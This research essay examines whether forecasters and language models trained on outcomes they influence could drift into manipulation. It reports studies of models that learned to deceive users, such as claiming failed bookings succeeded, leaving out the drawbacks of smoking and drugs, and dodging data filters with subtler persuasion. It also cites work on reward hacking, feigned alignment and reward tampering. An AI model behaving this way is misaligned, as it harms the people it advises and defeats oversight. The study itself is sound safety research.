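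Abram Demski described another kind of growth in a comment on *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019). The post argues that a forecaster would by default treat its own predictions like any other part of the world, and so would not aim for self-fulfilling ones. Demski imagined a person who often does what the forecaster predicts. Suppose this person cycles to work on 60% of days, and the forecaster predicts the more likely choice every morning. If the forecast changes the person's mind on a tenth of the days they would not have cycled, cycling rises to 64%. If that becomes a habit and the forecast has the same effect on the remaining days, it rises to 67.6%. The person's behaviour becomes more regular although neither the person nor the learning algorithm is searching for that result.

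Demski added that a forecaster that could anticipate this process might "jump ahead" to its end, which is closer to deliberate steering. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, argued that with enough search and exploration, training on events that the forecasts affect should produce a model that finds self-confirming predictions. John_Maxwell replied that a model can't use its own forecast as evidence while it is still deciding what to forecast. This disagreement is about what a capable model would compute internally, and it can't be resolved by looking at the gradients alone.

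### Half-formed manipulation

The main objection to gradual learning comes from interstice, a commenter on Byrnes's post *self supervised learning and manipulative predictions*. Interstice argued that training removes any output that lowers accuracy now, before it can bring a later benefit. For example, if a model predicts that the EU will pass laws on potatoes but the actual word is "corn", the update makes "corn" more likely and "potatoes" less likely, whether or not some other output would have led to a more predictable world.

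Byrnes replied that manipulation could arise from a reasoning mistake. Suppose a model assigns a high probability to X and a low one to Y, then infers that predicting X would cause Y. The correct response is to raise the probability of Y. If the model lowers the probability of X instead, it has chosen its output partly for the consequences. Byrnes expected the correct response to be more common, but saw no way to guarantee it. Manipulation could arise this way without a gradual path or exploration, but the argument gives no reason for such mistakes to become more frequent with training.

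The objection is strongest when training scores a model on every word. A newspaper's forecaster might be scored only on its final number. A half-formed threat then wouldn't lower its score as long as it reported that number honestly, so training would neither remove the threat nor reinforce it.

Small training steps can lead from honest forecasts to manipulative ones only if the expected score never falls along some path between them. Where the score is flat, the model moves along the path only by chance, so the score must also rise along most of the path for training to be likely to follow it.

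One of Armstrong's examples has no such path. An AI is asked to predict a small company's profit and answers £192,116,518,914.20. The digits can be split into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20, which are the alphabet positions of the letters in SUPERINT. The owner takes this as advice to build a superintelligence, which then earns exactly that profit. Changing one digit spoils the message, and every forecast between an ordinary profit and this one is badly wrong. A forecaster that learned in small steps would therefore immediately move back toward the ordinary profit.

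Small influence could grow into deliberate steering if a newspaper prints a paragraph of reasoning with its bank forecast. Suppose the bank's underlying risk is 30%, and clearer, more confident writing makes readers give the number more weight, which raises the slope. The most the forecaster can gain over an honest 30% then rises too, as it did for the event with a 70% chance. A further increase in the slope adds about 60 times as much to that gain at 0.3 as at 0.02. Because the forecast is below one half, the forecaster gains by reassuring readers rather than alarming them.

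If moderately confident writing made readers suspicious, the slope would fall before it rose, and there would be no continuous path from small influence to deliberate steering. Whether one exists therefore depends on how people respond to different kinds of writing, which the scoring rule doesn't determine.

### A bare number and a written forecast

A forecaster that publishes only a probability can change the number but not how strongly readers respond to it. The slope measures how much the event's true probability changes per unit change in the published number. Under the Brier reward, the forecaster's best report differs from the true probability by at most half the maximum slope, so if the slope is small, gradual learning ends after a small distortion.

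*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev et al., 2025) reports a simulation of a forecaster that had to discover its influence by experiment. The event had an underlying chance of 70% and a slope of 0.15, and the forecaster saw 100 outcomes at each step. After some exploration, the forecasts quickly converged to about 74.3% and the event's probability to about 70.6%, the values that give the best score. The forecaster had learned to use its influence, and its forecasts settled about four points above the event's probability.

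Repeating a forecast can increase its influence, even if the forecast is only a number. Tsoy and colleagues also consider events whose chance partly carries over from one period to the next, as a drug's reputation might. Suppose four fifths of the underlying chance carries over, and the forecaster counts each later score half as much as the one before. Their formulas then give a long-run forecast of 85% and a true chance of 77%. A forecast repeated in every period has a combined slope of about 0.47, although each single forecast has a slope of 0.15. But this growth requires training that credits a forecast with later scores, which training on separate questions doesn't do.

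Written reasoning gives the forecaster a second thing to vary. Suppose readers move the event's probability from q towards the forecast p, so that f(p) = αp + (1 − α)q. If p stays the same, the expected Brier reward changes with the slope at a rate of

(2p − 1)(p − q).

If a bank's underlying risk is 30%, a higher slope doesn't improve the average score of a 30% forecast. If the forecast is 20%, raising the slope by 0.1 improves the average score by 0.006, because readers help make the low forecast come true. If the forecast is 40%, the same change lowers the score by 0.002. A forecaster that misses by ten points in either direction equally often therefore gains 0.002 on average from writing that raises the slope by 0.1. So ordinary errors are enough to reward persuasive writing, even if the forecaster doesn't shade its numbers.

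The training signal for persuasive wording is weak, as it is for the forecast number itself. Suppose differences in wording make the slope vary by about 0.05 between rollouts. With one rollout per question, the reward for persuasive wording equals the noise after about 42,000 outcomes. If the newspaper publishes one of eight rollouts at random and training subtracts the group's mean, at most about a ninth of this reward remains.

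Some evidence suggests that wording can raise the slope. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to judge whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. They did so whether the prediction was right or wrong, so their overall accuracy didn't improve.

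Stronger persuasion didn't increase this effect. The mildly persuasive explanations fell just short of a significant effect, and reliance appeared to taper off when the explanations were extreme. A forecaster that gradually moved from neutral to exaggerated prose might therefore lose influence. But Marusich and colleagues wrote the prompts in advance, whereas training would keep whatever wording worked. Their participants also had no effect on whether a student passed, so the experiment measures readers' trust, not how much a forecast changes a real outcome.

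Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, found that an argument can have the opposite of its intended effect. They collected 3,000 ratings, on a five-point scale, of how plausible people found answers to common-sense questions. GPT-4o wrote the arguments. Arguments against a correct answer lowered its rating by more than a point on average, and arguments for an incorrect answer raised its rating by almost half a point. But arguments for a correct answer lowered its rating by 0.26 points on one set of questions and 0.44 on the other, perhaps because defending something obvious makes people doubt it. If readers of forecasts react the same way, arguing for a likely event could reduce the forecaster's influence at first, even if a better argument would increase it.

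### Eight actions and a decision-maker

In Hudson's 2025 experiment, a network's influence over a simulated decision-maker's choice among eight actions, each with eight possible outcomes, grew during training. The decision-maker chose with a softmax, so it was more likely to choose actions that looked better, but no action was certain to be chosen. Training used the logarithmic score to grade the network's prediction for the chosen action.

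Hudson writes that the influence "compounds throughout training", because making a badly predicted action look worse also makes its prediction less accurate.

Two actions from an example that Hudson quotes are enough to show when such an error grows. One action succeeds 50% of the time and the other 25%. The second is easier to predict, so an honest forecast for it has a better average logarithmic score (−0.56 compared with −0.69). Suppose its forecast stays honest, and each ten-point lead in predicted success multiplies the odds of choosing the better-looking action by about 2.7. The results for different forecasts of the first action are:

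| Forecast for the first action | Chance that the decision-maker chooses it | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92% | −0.683 |
| 46.5% | 90% | −0.682 |
| 26% | 52% | −0.700 |
| 6% | 13% | −0.676 |

A network that starts with an honest forecast of 50% lowers it to about 46.5% and stops, because lowering it further would worsen its score. If the network starts below about 26%, training moves its forecast to 6%. That forecast is badly wrong, but the network is rarely penalized for it because the decision-maker rarely chooses the action. In this case, slight shading of an honest forecast doesn't keep growing, but a large initial error does grow.

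An untrained network's many large errors may have helped influence to grow in Hudson's experiment. They can't be the whole explanation, because the results were much the same when Hudson first trained the network on historical data. Having eight actions and eight outcomes may also create rising paths from honest forecasts that don't exist in the two-action case.

The training program used an exact gradient through the softmax instead of estimating it from sampled outcomes. The experiment therefore shows that influence can compound once training measures it accurately, but not that a newspaper's forecaster would collect enough outcomes to measure it accurately.

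Hudson tested two versions of the zero-sum training described earlier. In one, the competitor was a frozen copy with identical predictions. The other used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different predictions from the same model. In both versions, accuracy across all eight actions and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

The two versions differed when the network had already learned to exploit its influence. Training against the frozen copy worked only about as well as removing the decision-maker's response from the gradient, since the two methods produce nearly identical updates. The network recovered faster and more fully with the dropout version. Hudson suggests that when the two sides' predictions differ slightly, the more accurate side gains if the decision-maker chooses the action they disagree about, and that this helps correct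 predictions for neglected actions.

### Language models that learn from people's reactions

The closest evidence of gradual learning in language models comes from training on users' approval, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, in repeated rounds. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation thumbs-up or thumbs-down. At first the model behaved well in almost every situation. Within a few rounds it had learned harmful behaviour, which then became more extreme. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded.

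The training method explored only through random variation in the model's answers. Williams and colleagues suggest that it was good at finding small changes to harmless answers that raised the reward. This is the kind of path Armstrong describes. It existed because each slightly more agreeable answer immediately earned slightly more approval.

One of Williams and colleagues' tasks resembles a forecast that affects its own event. Simulated users asked the model whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and decided after reading its answer. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. It had therefore learned to change an event to improve its later reward. The researchers call this setup unrealistic, and the model had sometimes behaved badly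 in it even before training.

The learned behaviour also carried over consistently to different versions of the same task, and often to other tasks. When only 2% of simulated users in therapy conversations rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. A forecaster might similarly learn which readers are easiest to influence, but it would probably learn much more slowly because its reward depends on noisy events rather than readers' approval. Training over longer conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and did not significantly increase harm.

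Filtering the training data sometimes made the manipulation less obvious. When another model removed conversations in which the assistant lied about a booking, the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. General tests for flattery and toxicity often showed little change in the trained models. Similarly, a developer who checked published forecasts only for threats could miss a forecaster that had learned to leave out inconvenient facts.

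A language model's wording can strongly influence people's opinions. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), people discussed immigration or the minimum wage with one of seven models from 2025. In the first of two experiments, conversations about immigration raised support for a policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Prompting the models to use more information made some more persuasive and others less so. Chen and colleagues told the models to persuade, so the results don't show that training on forecasts would lead to such influence.

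*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing a gradual path. Across three experiments, 76,977 people discussed political issues with language models. Each additional factual claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 percentage points. The study found this pattern across prompting strategies and did not test each claim separately, but the pattern suggests that readers' responses can change fairly gradually with wording.

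Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and used the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of openly available models by 2.32 percentage points, so ordinary variation between replies was enough for selection to increase persuasion. The gain for commercial models averaged only 0.63 points. The researchers suggest that those models' replies may have varied less, which would make selection less effective. A forecaster choosing among similar forecasts would be limited in the same way.

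Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A forecaster scored only on its number would not be directly penalized for inaccurate claims. But a 200-word message was much less persuasive than a conversation, and a newspaper prints only a message. The reward model was also trained on direct measurements of changes in opinion, whereas a forecaster would have to infer its persuasive power from whether banks failed.

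Results on training a model to persuade are mixed. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 people read texts on ten political issues. A small model was first trained on conspiracy texts. Supervised training on persuasive arguments then made it 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive, and further training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments added only 0.03. In contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant gain from supervised training on successful conversations. Dalmiere and colleagues' supervised model had examples to copy, so its improvement is weak evidence about whether a forecaster would discover persuasive writing by itself.

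Policy gradients can also improve persuasion. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made a three-billion-parameter model significantly better at changing another language model's views, though larger models remained better persuaders. The training used PPO and GRPO, families of methods that developers also use to train forecasters. But the goal was to persuade, which gives a far more direct training signal than a forecast's score. Depositors may also react differently from a language model.

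There is less evidence on whether mild exploitation of a reward leads to serious exploitation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that models that exploit a flawed measure in small ways can go on to hide their intentions and pretend to be aligned. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests language models in small grid worlds and finds that reinforcement learning doesn't correct failures caused by a flawed reward, and it suggests that better exploration and credit assignment may not be enough to fix them. Neither paper shows that a forecaster whose numbers are slightly distorted would go on to threaten people.

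According to Williams and colleagues, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a carefully designed series of tasks to see whether the models would progress from flattery to tampering with their own reward, and found tampering only in very rare cases. The tasks supplied the intermediate steps, whereas a forecaster would have to find them in its readers' reactions to ordinary forecasts.
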